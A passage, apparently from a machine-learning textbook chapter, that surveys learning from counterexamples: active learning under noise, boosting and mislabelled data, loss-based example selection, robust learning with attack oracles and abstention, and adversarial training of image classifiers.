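Noise also leads the learner to request labels that barely improve its rule. Suppose that one type of message makes up 1% of mail and is spam 51% of the time. Learning whether spam is the more likely label takes about 15,000 labels, and getting it wrong raises the error rate by only 0.02 percentage points. Rules that differ only on these messages have almost the same error, so the learner struggles to eliminate any of them and keeps requesting labels. *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention* (2022) calls this behaviour "noise-seeking" and lets the final rule abstain instead, with a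 penalty slightly below the expected penalty for a random guess. Its algorithm abstains only on inputs whose labels are close to a coin flip, and it needs exponentially fewer labels than passive learning. Zhu explains that without abstention, most guarantees of exponential savings assume little noise and simple classes of rules.

### What active learning gains in practice

As it stands, the disagreement rule doesn't help with large neural networks. They can match almost any data, so the surviving rules disagree about almost every new input, and the learner would ask for almost every label. Practitioners use heuristics instead. Uncertainty sampling picks inputs for which the network's prediction is least certain, for instance because its two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. Diversity-based methods pick inputs that differ from one another and from those already labeled.

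Werner, Schmidt-Thieme and Yalavarthi compared such heuristics with other ways to cope with scarce labels in *The Role of Active Learning in Modern Machine Learning* (2025). They trained an image classifier on three data sets, adding 500 labelled images per round and repeating every experiment 20 times. Active learning alone improved average accuracy over the run by 1–4% relative to random sampling, while data augmentation and semi-supervised methods improved it by up to 60%. Data augmentation trains on altered or blended copies of the labelled images, and the semi-supervised methods here started from a network pretrained on other or unlabelled images. Data augmentation and ready-made pretrained networks also needed much less computation than active learning, which retrains the network in every round, or 20 times for 10,000 labels. Pretraining on unlabelled images, however, took longer than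 a single run of at least one active learning method.

Active learning still helped when added to the best combination of the other two. Several uncertainty-based methods beat random sampling by a small but statistically significant margin, with little difference among them, while some diversity-based methods did no better than random. Werner and colleagues recommend active learning only to people who need the last few percentage points of performance.

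Gains can be much larger elsewhere. *Active learning for photonic crystals* (2026) uses a data set of 11,376 designs for photonic crystals, which are materials with a repeating structure that affects light. It reports that uncertainty sampling needed 935 labelled examples on average to match the accuracy that random sampling reached with 2,500.

*Stream-Based Active Learning with Cooperative Neural Networks for Data-Efficient Partial Inverse Design* (2026) also reports a large reduction in the labels needed, in the design of a car window seal, but the result depends on the measure. The model reached an $R^2$ of 0.97 with 20,000 selected labels instead of 40,000 random ones. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that a model explains, and it penalizes large errors heavily. At its most efficient point, with about 76,000 labels, active learning had a better $R^2$ than any random sample, but its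 average absolute error was 0.063, against 0.050 for 60,000 random labels. Selecting the data apparently prevented some large errors but made typical predictions slightly worse, which someone who wants a robust rule might accept.

A gain of a few per cent over random sampling is hard to distinguish from chance. According to *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported performance of random sampling varies by up to 13% between studies that use the same data and settings. The review also cites a study in which uncertainty sampling did worse than random sampling for much of the run. It finds the largest gains for strategies that combine uncertainty with diversity.

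*Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues, 2025) attributes the contradictory results in active learning research to the many settings involved in the experiments. It cites one earlier study in which random sampling beat most active strategies in 89% of experiments, and several surveys that each recommend a different method. Its own experiments covered about 4.6 million combinations of data set, model, strategy, batch size and other settings.

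*BoSS* (Huseljic, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much better selection could get. Several existing strategies each propose batches of images, and a selector uses the true labels to pick the batch that improves accuracy most. To limit computation, the selector retrains only the last layer of a large pretrained network. Current strategies fell noticeably short of this selector, especially on large data sets with many classes, and no single strategy was best throughout training. Better batches were evidently available, but a learner without the labels has only rough ways to identify them.

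*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a factory inspection system that stores features of normal products and flags anything too different from them. The study simulated an inspector who reviews the system's errors one at a time and corrects them. For a system that started with ten normal samples, the corrections closed a median 66% of the performance gap to a system with the full training set, and they significantly improved performance on 12 of 15 product categories. Reviewing the errors in random order worked as well as starting with those on which the system was least certain. In a control experiment, giving the system the same number of labels during its original training produced the same gain. The benefit therefore seems to have come from having more labels, not from correcting errors.

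### Boosting

When examples are already labeled, a learner can look for its errors directly. Boosting does this on a fixed training set, and it can be derived almost mechanically from Hedge, the algorithm that reduces the weight of each rule that makes a mistake.

In the 1990s Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire exchanged the roles of rules and examples. Hedge keeps weights on the rules while examples arrive one at a time. In boosting, the weights are on the $n$ training examples and the rules arrive one at a time. They come from a weak learner, a procedure that can do slightly better than guessing on any weighting of the examples. Formally, the examples that its rule gets right always carry at least $1/2 + \gamma$ of the weight, for some $\gamma > 0$. Each round has three steps:

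1. The weak learner receives the weighted examples and returns a rule.
2. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every example that the rule gets right by $e^{-\eta}$.
3. It rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

After $T$ rounds, the final prediction rule is the majority vote of the $T$ rules.

In Hedge's terms, an example now suffers a loss of 1 whenever a rule gets it right. Hedge's expected loss in a round is the share of weight on the examples that the rule gets right, which is at least $1/2 + \gamma$. Let $k$ be the number of rules that are right about the hardest example, the one that the fewest rules get right. The regret bound for Hedge then gives

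$$T\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\right) - k \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2}\ln n}.$$

If $T$ is greater than $\ln n/(2\gamma^2)$, then $k > T/2$, so more than half of the rules are right about the hardest example. The same holds for every other example, so the vote makes no errors on the training set. With 1,000 examples and a weak learner that is right on 60% of the weight, 346 rounds are enough.

This version requires $\gamma$ in advance. Freund and Schapire's AdaBoost (adaptive boosting) instead adjusts each step to the rule it has just received. If the rule errs on a share $e$ of the weight, AdaBoost multiplies the weights of the examples the rule gets right by $e/(1-e)$ and gives the rule $\ln\frac{1-e}{e}$ votes. Before rescaling, the correctly classified examples have a total weight of $(1-e)\cdot\frac{e}{1-e} = e$, the same as the misclassified ones. Each new round therefore starts with half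 the weight on the previous rule's errors, so repeating that rule would be no better than a coin toss.

AdaBoost comes close to what Buchholz and Raidl describe, except that its problematic data are not new. This is an advantage because a critic's stream no longer follows the distribution $P$, whereas AdaBoost's training set remains an ordinary random sample. The vote must classify every example in that sample correctly, with all of them counting equally, so the usual i.i.d. argument applies to the vote. The drawback is a richer class, because votes among 346 rules can fit far more labellings than a single rule can.

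The assumption that a weak learner exists is stronger than it looks, because a single contradiction in the training set is enough to break it and invalidate the guarantee. If the same message appears twice, once labeled spam and once labeled harmless, every rule gets exactly one of the two copies right. When all the weight is split equally between those copies, no rule does better than 50%, so no weak learner exists.

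### How bad labels attract the weight

If AdaBoost is trained on 1,000 messages, ten of which have the wrong label, and its first rule classifies every message correctly, the rule will still appear to make ten errors. In the next round, those ten messages carry half the total weight, so each counts as much as 99 correctly labelled messages. The algorithm then concentrates on fitting the labelling errors.

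In 2008 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that random label noise can make a large family of boosting algorithms, including AdaBoost, no more accurate than guessing. They constructed a simple data set that such an algorithm learns perfectly from clean labels, but fails to learn if each label is flipped at random with any fixed probability above zero. da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues (2025) have since proposed a boosting algorithm for the agnostic setting. It reduces the problem to the noiseless case and then filters out poor rules, and the number of examples it needs is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

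Mislabelled examples are a problem for any method that trains on apparent errors, and the problem grows as the rule improves. If 1% of mail is mislabelled, labelling mistakes make up about half of a filter's apparent errors when its true error rate is 1%, and about ten in eleven when that rate falls to 0.1%.

Ordinary training of a neural network already gives more influence, to some extent, to the examples the network gets wrong. If the network gives the correct label a probability $p$, the usual loss is $-\ln p$, and its gradient with respect to the network's score for that label has size $1-p$. An example with $p = 0.999$ therefore has almost no effect on the weights. Because the size of this gradient never exceeds 1, a mislabelled example has a limited influence on any one step, unlike in AdaBoost, where the example's weight can grow round after round.

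Hard example mining strengthens this tendency. It is common in object detection, where a program examines thousands of regions of an image and nearly all of them are background. If only one region in a thousand contains an object, a detector that is right about 99% of background regions still raises about ten false alarms per object. The older procedure is to train the detector, run it on images, add its false alarms to the training set and repeat. In 2016 Abhinav Shrivastava, Abhinav Gupta and Ross Girshick made the selection part of each training step. Their method computes the loss on every region but updates the weights using only the regions with the highest loss. Another approach multiplies the loss by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to the correct class, so the loss on an example with $p = 0.9$ falls to a hundredth of its original value. These methods suit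 background regions because so many of them are easy and their labels are fairly reliable.

Retraining on misclassified examples has a different purpose, to break a network's reliance on shortcuts. If most pictures of water birds show water, a network may learn to recognize the water. Its errors are then mostly water birds on land and land birds on water. In 2021, Evan Liu, Chelsea Finn and colleagues proposed training a network briefly, then training a second network that gives more weight to the training examples the first got wrong. They measured accuracy on the group that was classified worst. Averaged over four tasks, their method closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and a method that is given each training example's group. This supports the idea that training on errors makes a rule more robust, though the type of weakness was known in advance. Liu and Finn's method still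 needed group labels on a small validation set to choose its settings, such as how long to train the first network.

### Scoring examples by what the learner can still learn

High loss can mean that an example is new to the network, that its label is wrong, or that nobody could predict the label from the input. Only the first type is worth more training. Sören Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2022 to separate them by using a second network, the reference, which they trained on other data. They score an example by its reducible loss:

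$$\text{loss under the current network} - \text{loss under the reference}.$$

The reference model has learned the general pattern but has never seen this example, so it also has a high loss when the label is wrong or unpredictable, and the two losses cancel. Four messages illustrate the calculation.

| Message | Probability of its label: current network | Probability of its label: reference | Loss | Reducible loss |
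|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar spam | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Harmless message labelled as spam | 0.01 | 0.01 | 4.61 | 0 |
| Message that could be either | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Disguised spam that the network has yet to learn | 0.10 | 0.90 | 2.30 | 2.20 |

Choosing the example with the highest loss would select the mislabelled message, while choosing by reducible loss selects the disguised spam. On Clothing-1M, a set of about a million web images, many of them wrongly labelled, Mindermann and colleagues' method needed 18 times fewer training steps than ordinary shuffling and reached 2% higher accuracy.

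The reference is also the method's weak point. If its training data had no examples of the disguise, it would also give the disguised spam a probability of perhaps 0.10, and the reducible loss would be zero. The score filters out noise because the reference predicts it poorly, and it filters out completely new types of error for the same reason.

In 2024 Zhenghao Lin and colleagues applied the idea to large language models by selecting individual tokens, the word fragments that a language model learns to predict. They trained only on tokens whose loss was much higher under the current model than under a reference model. After training on mathematical text, their models matched a strong earlier model's score on competition problems while using 3% as many training tokens.

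Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and learns from which attempts succeed, gives a more direct reason to avoid the hardest examples. In a common version, the training algorithm adjusts the model in proportion to the difference between each attempt's reward and the average reward for that problem. If all the attempts fail or all succeed, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the variance of the rewards is $p(1-p)$ when a share $p$ of attempts succeeds, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$.

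In 2025 Thomas Foster, Jakob Foerster and colleagues found that, during training on two widely used mathematical data sets, models solved many problems either on every attempt or on none, which made those problems useless for learning. They changed the training to favour problems that the model solved on only some attempts, and this consistently improved performance across the algorithms and data sets they tried. A problem that the model always fails is the clearest counterexample to its current abilities, but the model can't learn from it in this kind of training until at least one attempt succeeds.

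## What counterexamples can guarantee about robustness

An attack oracle checks a rule only against altered versions of inputs whose labels are already known. If the alterations don't change the correct label, every failure it finds is a counterexample that needs no further labelling.

### Perturbation sets and attack oracles

The perturbation set $U(x)$ of an input $x$ contains every altered version of $x$ that an attacker may produce. For a spam message, it might contain all rewordings that still advertise the same product. The robust error of a rule $h$ is the probability that a random example has at least one alteration that $h$ gets wrong:

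$$\text{robust error of } h = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim P}\big[h(z) \ne y \text{ for some } z \in U(x)\big].$$

A filter that marks messages scoring 512 or higher as spam catches a spam message that scores 560. If the sender can reword it to score 500, the message still adds to the filter's robust error.

In *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro asked what a learner can achieve if it doesn't know the perturbation set and can learn about it only through an attack oracle. The learner submits a rule and a labelled example. A perfect attack oracle either returns an altered version of the example that the rule gets wrong or correctly reports that none exists. To protect a rule against several kinds of alteration, a developer can build one oracle for each kind and call them in turn.

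### CycleRobust

Their simplest algorithm, CycleRobust, needs a training set of $m$ i.i.d. examples, a perfect attack oracle, and an online learner that changes its rule only after a mistake. It works as follows:

1. Start with the rule $h$ that the online learner holds before it has seen any data.
2. Go through the training examples in order, and for each example $(x, y)$ ask the oracle for an alteration that fools $h$.
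3. If the oracle returns an alteration $z$, give $(z, y)$ to the online learner as its next example, and let $h$ be its updated rule.
4. At the end of the pass, stop and return $h$ if the oracle found nothing. Otherwise start another pass.

Suppose the online learner is the halving algorithm with 1,024 possible cutoffs, and the training set contains two messages. One is spam that scores 560, but its sender can reword it to get any score down to 460. The other is harmless, scores 440 and never changes.

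The filter starts with a cutoff of 512. The oracle returns a version of the spam that scores 500, so only cutoffs up to 500 remain, and the filter moves to the middle of them, 250. It now blocks the harmless message, which eliminates all cutoffs up to 440 and moves the filter to 470. In the second pass, the oracle finds that a rewording with a score of 465 gets through, because the correction for the harmless message undid some of the protection against spam. The filter moves to 453, which classifies both messages and all their alterations correctly. The third pass finds no errors, and the algorithm stops.

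To see why the procedure always stops, suppose some rule in the class has zero robust error. That rule correctly labels every alteration the oracle could return, so the examples that reach the online learner form a realizable stream. The learner updates only when its current rule is wrong, so each update follows a mistake. The Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes on such a stream, where $d$ is the Littlestone dimension of the class. Every pass except the last contains a mistake, so there are at most $d+1$ passes and $m(d+1)$ oracle calls.

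### Why the rule resists attacks on new examples

A pass through the training set that finds no counterexamples shows only that the rule is robust on that set. The usual online-to-batch conversion can't extend this result to new messages, because it requires the learner to see each example once and without selection. Montasser and colleagues use a different argument, which relies on the final rule depending on only a few examples.

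We call a training example a trigger if the oracle ever returned an altered version of it. There are at most $d$ triggers. Deleting any other example would leave the final rule unchanged, provided the oracle always answers the same question in the same way.

Now divide the training set into $2d$ equal blocks. The triggers lie in at most $d$ of them, so CycleRobust would have produced the same rule from some half of the blocks. The examples in the other half had no influence on the rule, yet it was robust on all of them. For one particular choice of $d$ blocks, a rule with robust error above $\varepsilon$ passes this test with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m/2}$. There are at most $4^d$ ways to choose the blocks, so the probability that the final rule has robust error above $\varepsilon$ is at most

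$$4^d e^{-\varepsilon m/2}.$$

For $d = 10$, 700 examples are enough to be 95% sure of a robust error of at most 5%. CycleRobust then makes at most 7,700 oracle calls, at most ten of which return a counterexample. In general, the number of examples needed is of order $(d + \ln(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$.

This comes close to what Buchholz and Raidl hoped for. The learner trains on at most ten altered messages, but for at least 95% of new messages its final rule withstands every permitted alteration, including those the oracle never showed it. The argument works because the oracle chooses only the alterations. The messages themselves are still a random sample, so those that produced no counterexamples can serve as a test.

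The result has demanding conditions. The class must contain a perfectly robust rule, the oracle must never miss a weakness, and future attackers must stay within the same perturbation set. The Littlestone dimension $d$ must also be much smaller than the training set size $m$. Because $d$ is never below the VC dimension, it is at least $m$ for a neural network that can match any labelling of its training inputs, and the bound then gives no guarantee.

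### Robustly learnable means online learnable

Montasser and colleagues proved that a learner who depends on a perfect attack oracle can robustly learn a class under every perturbation set if and only if the class is online learnable, meaning its Littlestone dimension is finite. They used an algorithm called CycleRobust to show that online learnability is sufficient, and constructed a problem in which clean data are useless to show that it is necessary.

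In a spam version of their construction, there are only two messages, and they are equally common. The harmless one scores 1 and the spam scores 1,024. The harmless message can be altered to any score below the true cutoff $c$, and the spam to any score from $c$ upward. The learner may know both messages and their labels from the start, but it doesn't know $c$. Any other cutoff misclassifies an altered version of one of the messages, so its robust error is at least 50%.

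The learner therefore has to find $c$ through the oracle. When its cutoff is too low, the oracle returns the altered harmless message closest to that cutoff, so the learner finds out only that $c$ is higher. A cutoff that is too high likewise shows only that $c$ is lower. Binary search finds $c$ in about ten queries. The general lower bound on queries is half the base-2 logarithm of the number of cutoffs, or about five here. If the cutoff can be any real number, no fixed number of queries is enough.

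The result depends on what the learner knows about the attacker. Montasser and colleagues showed earlier that a finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning if the learner knows the perturbation set. Cutoffs on the real line have a VC dimension of 1, so a learner can make them robust against known perturbations but not, in general, against perturbations it discovers only through counterexamples.

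For a class of Littlestone dimension $d$ other than cutoffs, the known lower bound on oracle calls can be as small as order $\log\log d$. This bound holds because every such class contains about $\log_2 d$ rules that behave like cutoffs. CycleRobust needs on the order of $d^2$ calls for a fixed $\varepsilon$, and nobody has determined the optimal number for every class.

### Fewer examples, more attacks

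A second algorithm, RLUA (Robust Learner against Unknown Adversaries), needs a number of labelled examples that doesn't depend on the Littlestone dimension. It runs CycleRobust on every small subset of the training set to get a large collection of rules. It then has to find all the alterations that matter to these rules, without knowing the perturbation set.

To do this, RLUA submits artificial rules to the oracle. For each training example, it keeps a list of the alterations found so far. It builds a rule that classifies an input correctly only if some alteration on the list gets the same label as that input from every rule in the collection. Any counterexample must therefore be an alteration whose labels from the collection differ from those of every alteration on the list. RLUA adds it to the list and queries the oracle again. When the oracle finds no more counterexamples, RLUA runs boosting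 on the listed alterations and returns a majority vote.

The number of examples RLUA needs depends on the VC dimension $d_{VC}$ and on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, the largest number of rules whose answers can take every possible combination as the input varies. But the number of oracle calls grows exponentially with both dimensions. RLUA also needs an oracle that can attack strange rules from outside the class.

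Both algorithms have counterparts for classes without a perfectly robust rule. The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Labelled examples | Oracle calls | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleRobust | $d/\varepsilon$ | $d^2/\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| RLUA | $d_{VC}\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon$ | $d$ times a number exponential in $d_{VC}^2 d^{*2}$ | $\varepsilon$ |
| Weighted majority, no perfect rule | $d/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2/\varepsilon^4$ | twice the best in the class, plus $\varepsilon$ |
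| RLUA, no perfect rule | $m = d_{VC}\,d^{*2}/\varepsilon^2$ | $d \cdot 2^m$ | the best in the class, plus $\varepsilon$ |

The weighted majority learner lowers the weight of every rule that an alteration fools. If the most robust rule in the class has a robust error of 10%, this learner can guarantee no better than about 20%. The last learner removes this factor of two by running CycleRobust on every subset of the training set to find the largest one on which a rule can be perfectly robust. A training set of 100 examples has more than $10^{30}$ subsets.

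### Attackers who miss things

A perfect attack oracle would find an alteration that fools a rule whenever one exists. Such an oracle is usually infeasible, because this search is generally intractable even for simple perturbation sets. Practical attack programs mostly follow the gradient of the loss and can miss an existing weakness.

Suppose the learner has only an imperfect attacker, and some rule in the class withstands all of its attacks. The learner can let the attacker alter new examples one at a time, update after each successful attack, and keep the first rule that survives a long enough run. With a mistake bound of 10, the earlier calculation for the rule that goes longest without an error applies unchanged, so 1,188 attempted attacks are enough to be 95% sure that this attacker fools the chosen rule on at most 5% of new examples.

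The guarantee holds only against the attacker used in training, and only if that attacker doesn't learn. A filter trained against a program that replaces letters with digits could fail against one that inserts spaces. If the attacker never finds a successful alteration, every rule that is accurate on unaltered messages meets the guarantee. But the method doesn't depend on how the attacker works, so a developer who discovers a new attack can train against it in the same way.

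### Attackers who adapt

Montasser and colleagues also considered a live attacker, who sees the learner's current rule and alters each message before it arrives. The learner sees only the altered message, predicts a label, and then receives the true one. If some rule in the class is robust to all permitted alterations, the stream of altered messages is realizable, and every successful attack is a mistake on that stream. The attacker therefore succeeds at most $d$ times, even if it changes methods or finds a better program halfway through. With 1,024 cutoffs, the limit is ten.

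Extra clean data can't always reduce the number of successful attacks. In the problem with two messages, an attacker can force about five successes even if the learner is given both messages exactly.

The bound applies only while the learner keeps updating. If the developer freezes the filter after the third successful attack, a spammer who finds a fourth rewording that works can send it a million times, and every copy will get through. The same rewording would have worked only once if the filter were still learning. An attacker can also wait to attack until the developer has frozen the filter. A limit on total mistakes therefore does not bound the robust error of the final prediction rule.

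### When an opponent also picks the clean examples

The guarantees for a frozen rule assume that the clean examples come from a fixed distribution. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) removes this assumption. In each round, the opponent shows an altered input $z$, the learner predicts its label, and the opponent then reveals a clean input $x$ that could have produced $z$, and the label of $x$. The setting assumes that the learner knows the perturbation set and that some rule in the class correctly labels every permitted alteration of every clean input.

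The optimal mistake bound, the number of mistakes an opponent can force, is again the depth of the deepest complete tree that the class shatters. Each branching point now holds two clean inputs, one labeled 0 and one labeled 1, that share at least one alteration. The opponent shows the shared alteration, waits for the prediction, and claims that it came from the input whose label the learner did not predict. A path through the tree picks one input at each branching point. The class shatters the tree if, for every path, some rule in the class gives the right label to all alterations of the picked inputs.

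This number never exceeds the ordinary Littlestone dimension, because replacing each pair with its shared alteration gives an ordinary shattered tree. It can be much smaller. Suppose spam scores lie between 0 and 1, and an attacker can change every digit of a score after the second decimal place. A cutoff such as 0.505 can't be robust for a message that scores 0.50, since the attacker can move the score to either side. Only about 100 cutoffs still matter, and an opponent can force at most 6 mistakes. To force endless errors in the ordinary game, the opponent has to place inputs ever closer to the cutoff, but such inputs can't occur here because a robust rule exists.

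If no rule is perfectly robust, the optimal regret over $T$ rounds is of order $\sqrt{LT}$, up to a factor of $\sqrt{\log T}$, where $L$ is the depth of the tree. A learner given only a finite list of possible perturbation sets can run one copy of the algorithm for each and follow the majority. It drops copies that make mistakes and restarts with the full list when none remain. Doubling the length of the list adds only about $L+1$ mistakes.

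The weak point is the assumption that the opponent reveals the clean input after each round. A spam filter would have to see what each message looked like before the spammer disguised it. Ashkezari leaves open whether a learner can succeed without this information.

### Letting the learner abstain

All of these results need a perturbation set, and a real opponent may send an input outside it. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) drops the perturbation set and lets the learner abstain. The stream mixes i.i.d. inputs from a clean distribution with any number of arbitrary inputs inserted by an opponent, and every label is correct. The learner is penalized for each wrong prediction and for each abstention on a clean input. Abstaining on an inserted input carries no penalty, but the learner is never told which inputs were inserted.

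For cutoffs on a line, the learner can use the disagreement rule from active learning, abstaining where that rule would ask for a label. It then makes no mistakes, and by the earlier calculation it abstains on about 20 clean messages in 10,000 rounds. Inserted messages can only narrow the gap in which the surviving cutoffs disagree.

As in active learning, this cautious strategy fails for classes with an infinite star number, such as intervals. Risking an occasional mistake works better. If spam occupies one range of scores, the learner can answer "harmless" between two harmless messages and "spam" between two spam messages, and abstain otherwise. It makes at most one mistake, because that mistake shows it where the spam is.

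Goel and colleagues extended this to every class of finite VC dimension, for a learner that knows the clean distribution. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, improved the guarantee with a short proof. Let $\rho_k(V)$ be the probability that the surviving rules $V$ can label $k$ random clean inputs in every possible way. The learner measures its remaining uncertainty by

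$$\Theta(V) = 1 + \beta\rho_1(V) + \beta^2\rho_2(V) + \dots + \beta^{d_{VC}}\rho_{d_{VC}}(V),$$

where $\beta$ is a number that the designer chooses. For each new input, the learner computes what $\Theta$ would become under either label. If both values exceed three quarters of the current one, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so every mistake multiplies $\Theta$ by at most $3/4$. Since $\Theta$ starts at no more than $(1+\beta)^{d_{VC}}$ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

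$$\frac{d_{VC}\ln(1+\beta)}{\ln(4/3)}.$$

For cutoffs, $\rho_1$ is the share of clean mail in the gap where the surviving cutoffs disagree. A new message in the gap divides it in two, and both values can exceed three quarters of $\Theta$ only if the whole gap holds less than $1/\beta$ of clean mail. With $\beta = 10{,}000$, the learner abstains only when fewer than one clean message in 10,000 falls in the gap. In general, the learner abstains on a clean input with probability at most $2/\beta$. If $\beta$ equals the number of rounds, the learner therefore abstains on at most two clean inputs on average. For 10,000 rounds and a VC dimension of 10, it makes at most 320 mistakes, however many inputs the opponent inserts. It updates only after mistakes, so it learns entirely from counterexamples and needs no labels for the inputs on which it abstains.

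The problem is much harder when the learner doesn't know the clean distribution. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first guarantee for every class of finite VC dimension in this case, with mistakes and abstentions on clean examples both growing roughly like $T^{3/4}$. This guarantee holds against opponents who fix their insertions in advance. Blanchard and colleagues later reduced the sum of the two to order $\sqrt{d_{VC}T}$ and proved that no learner can do better on every class. For a VC dimension of 1 and 10,000 rounds, this lowers the bound from about 1,000 to about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms.

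The limit arises because an opponent can make clean and inserted inputs look alike. Ignoring constants, the opponent prepares 100 blocks of 100 inputs, such that any prediction has about a 1% chance of being wrong, and secretly draws one block from the clean distribution. A learner that always answers makes about 100 mistakes over the 10,000 inputs. A learner that always abstains is penalized only on the clean block, but that still adds up to 100 penalties.

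If the opponent reacts to the learner and the clean distribution is unknown, the guarantees so far cover only classes with additional structure, such as linear rules. Noisy labels are another difficulty, as in active learning. *Adversarial Resilience against Clean-Label Attacks in Realizable and Noisy Settings* (Heinzler, 2025) corrects some inaccuracies in Goel and colleagues' proofs and extends the approach to randomly flipped labels, but only for cutoffs.

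A guarantee that allows abstention protects against unforeseen inputs in a weaker sense than a guarantee on robust error does. Declining an inserted input carries no penalty, so a filter that refers every disguised message to a person can meet the guarantee perfectly without learning to recognize the disguise.

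## Adversarial training of neural networks

In adversarial training, developers run a loop similar to CycleRobust's on large neural networks, with a gradient-based search in place of a perfect attack oracle. CycleRobust's guarantee does not cover these networks, and the evidence for adversarial training comes from experiments.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss on the training examples as they are. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed minimizing the average loss on the worst permitted alteration of each example:

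$$\min_w \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \; \max_{z \in U(x_i)} \ell(h_w(z), y_i),$$

where $h_w$ is the network with weights $w$. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the developer's.

For images, $U(x)$ usually contains every image whose pixels each differ from those of $x$ by at most a fixed amount. The standard test is CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", with a limit of 8 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. People barely notice most changes of that size. One training step works as follows:

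1. Take a small batch of training images and add random noise to each, within the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels (not the weights), and move every pixel a small step in whichever direction raises the loss.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than the limit allows. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times.
4. Update the weights by ordinary gradient descent on the altered images, with their original labels.

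Mądry and colleagues used seven search steps of size 2. Step 4 treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which alteration is worst. This is justified for smooth losses because, by Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst alteration is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. Neural networks don't quite meet the theorem's conditions, and the search finds only an approximate maximum, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

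To check whether the search was missing much, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several test images. The final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers, so another gradient-based search is unlikely to do far better. This is weaker evidence about searches that don't use gradients.

### A linear example

For a linear rule, the worst alteration has a formula. Suppose the rule predicts the sign of $w \cdot x$, labels are $-1$ and $+1$, and an attacker may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$. The rule is right when $y(w \cdot x)$ is positive. The attacker lowers this number most by shifting coordinate $j$ by the full $\varepsilon$ against the sign of $y w_j$, which subtracts $\varepsilon|w_j|$. The lowest value is therefore

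$$y(w \cdot x) - \varepsilon\big(|w_1| + \dots + |w_d|\big).$$

If an attacker can change each input feature by up to a fixed amount, adversarial training of a linear rule is ordinary training with each example's score for the correct label reduced in proportion to the sum of the absolute values of the weights. *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) uses the general form, in which other limits on the attacker lead to other measures of the weights' size.

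This example is adapted from one that Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues analysed in 2018. Each input has 101 coordinates. The first equals the label in 95% of examples and its opposite in the rest. Each of the other 100 is a tenth of the label plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.

A rule that gives each of the 101 coordinates a weight of 1 is right on about 99.98% of examples, because the noise mostly cancels out. If an attacker can change every coordinate by up to 0.2, the typical value of $y(w \cdot x)$ drops from 11 to $11 - 0.2 \times 101 = -9.2$, and the rule fails on about 99.9% of the altered examples. A rule that uses only the first coordinate is right on 95% of examples, with or without the attacker.

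Training on altered inputs moves the weights from the accurate rule toward the robust one. Ignoring noise, a typical example with the label $+1$ has 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the others. The attacker changes these to 0.8 and $-0.1$. The equal-weight rule, with every weight equal to 1, misclassifies the altered input, so the perceptron adds that input to the weights, which become 1.8 for the first coordinate and 0.9 for the rest. After six such updates the weights are 5.8 and 0.4, and the rule labels the altered example correctly.

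Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable in this problem because the attacker can make the 100 weak coordinates of one class look exactly like those of the other. These coordinates help only when no one tampers with them.

### Comparison with online learning

Each altered input depends on the current network, as in online learning against an adaptive opponent. When an image is used again later in training, it is altered again to target the updated weights.

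But the images and their labels come from a fixed collection, and the alterations stay within a set that the developer chose beforehand. The resulting data differ only slightly from the old data. If all the cats in the training set appear in daylight, the search will produce slightly distorted cats in daylight and never a cat at night. Buchholz and Raidl asked for new data that cause the learner problems, and adversarial training produces data that cause problems but contain little that is new.

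Some recent work comes closer to training on a stream of data. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) studies how robustness depends on scale. It uses image generators to make up to 100 million CIFAR-10-like pictures per training run, enough for the network to see nearly every picture only once. The generators don't select pictures that the network gets wrong, so still only the alteration step searches for failures.

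### Progress on image benchmarks

After ordinary training, Mądry and colleagues' larger network labelled 95.2% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Adversarial training lowered this to 87.3%, but the network also labelled 45.8% correctly after a 20-step search had altered them. Two options that needed less computation failed. Networks trained against a one-step search learned to handle its predictable alterations but had no resistance to longer searches. Small networks trained against a longer search sometimes assigned every image to the same class.

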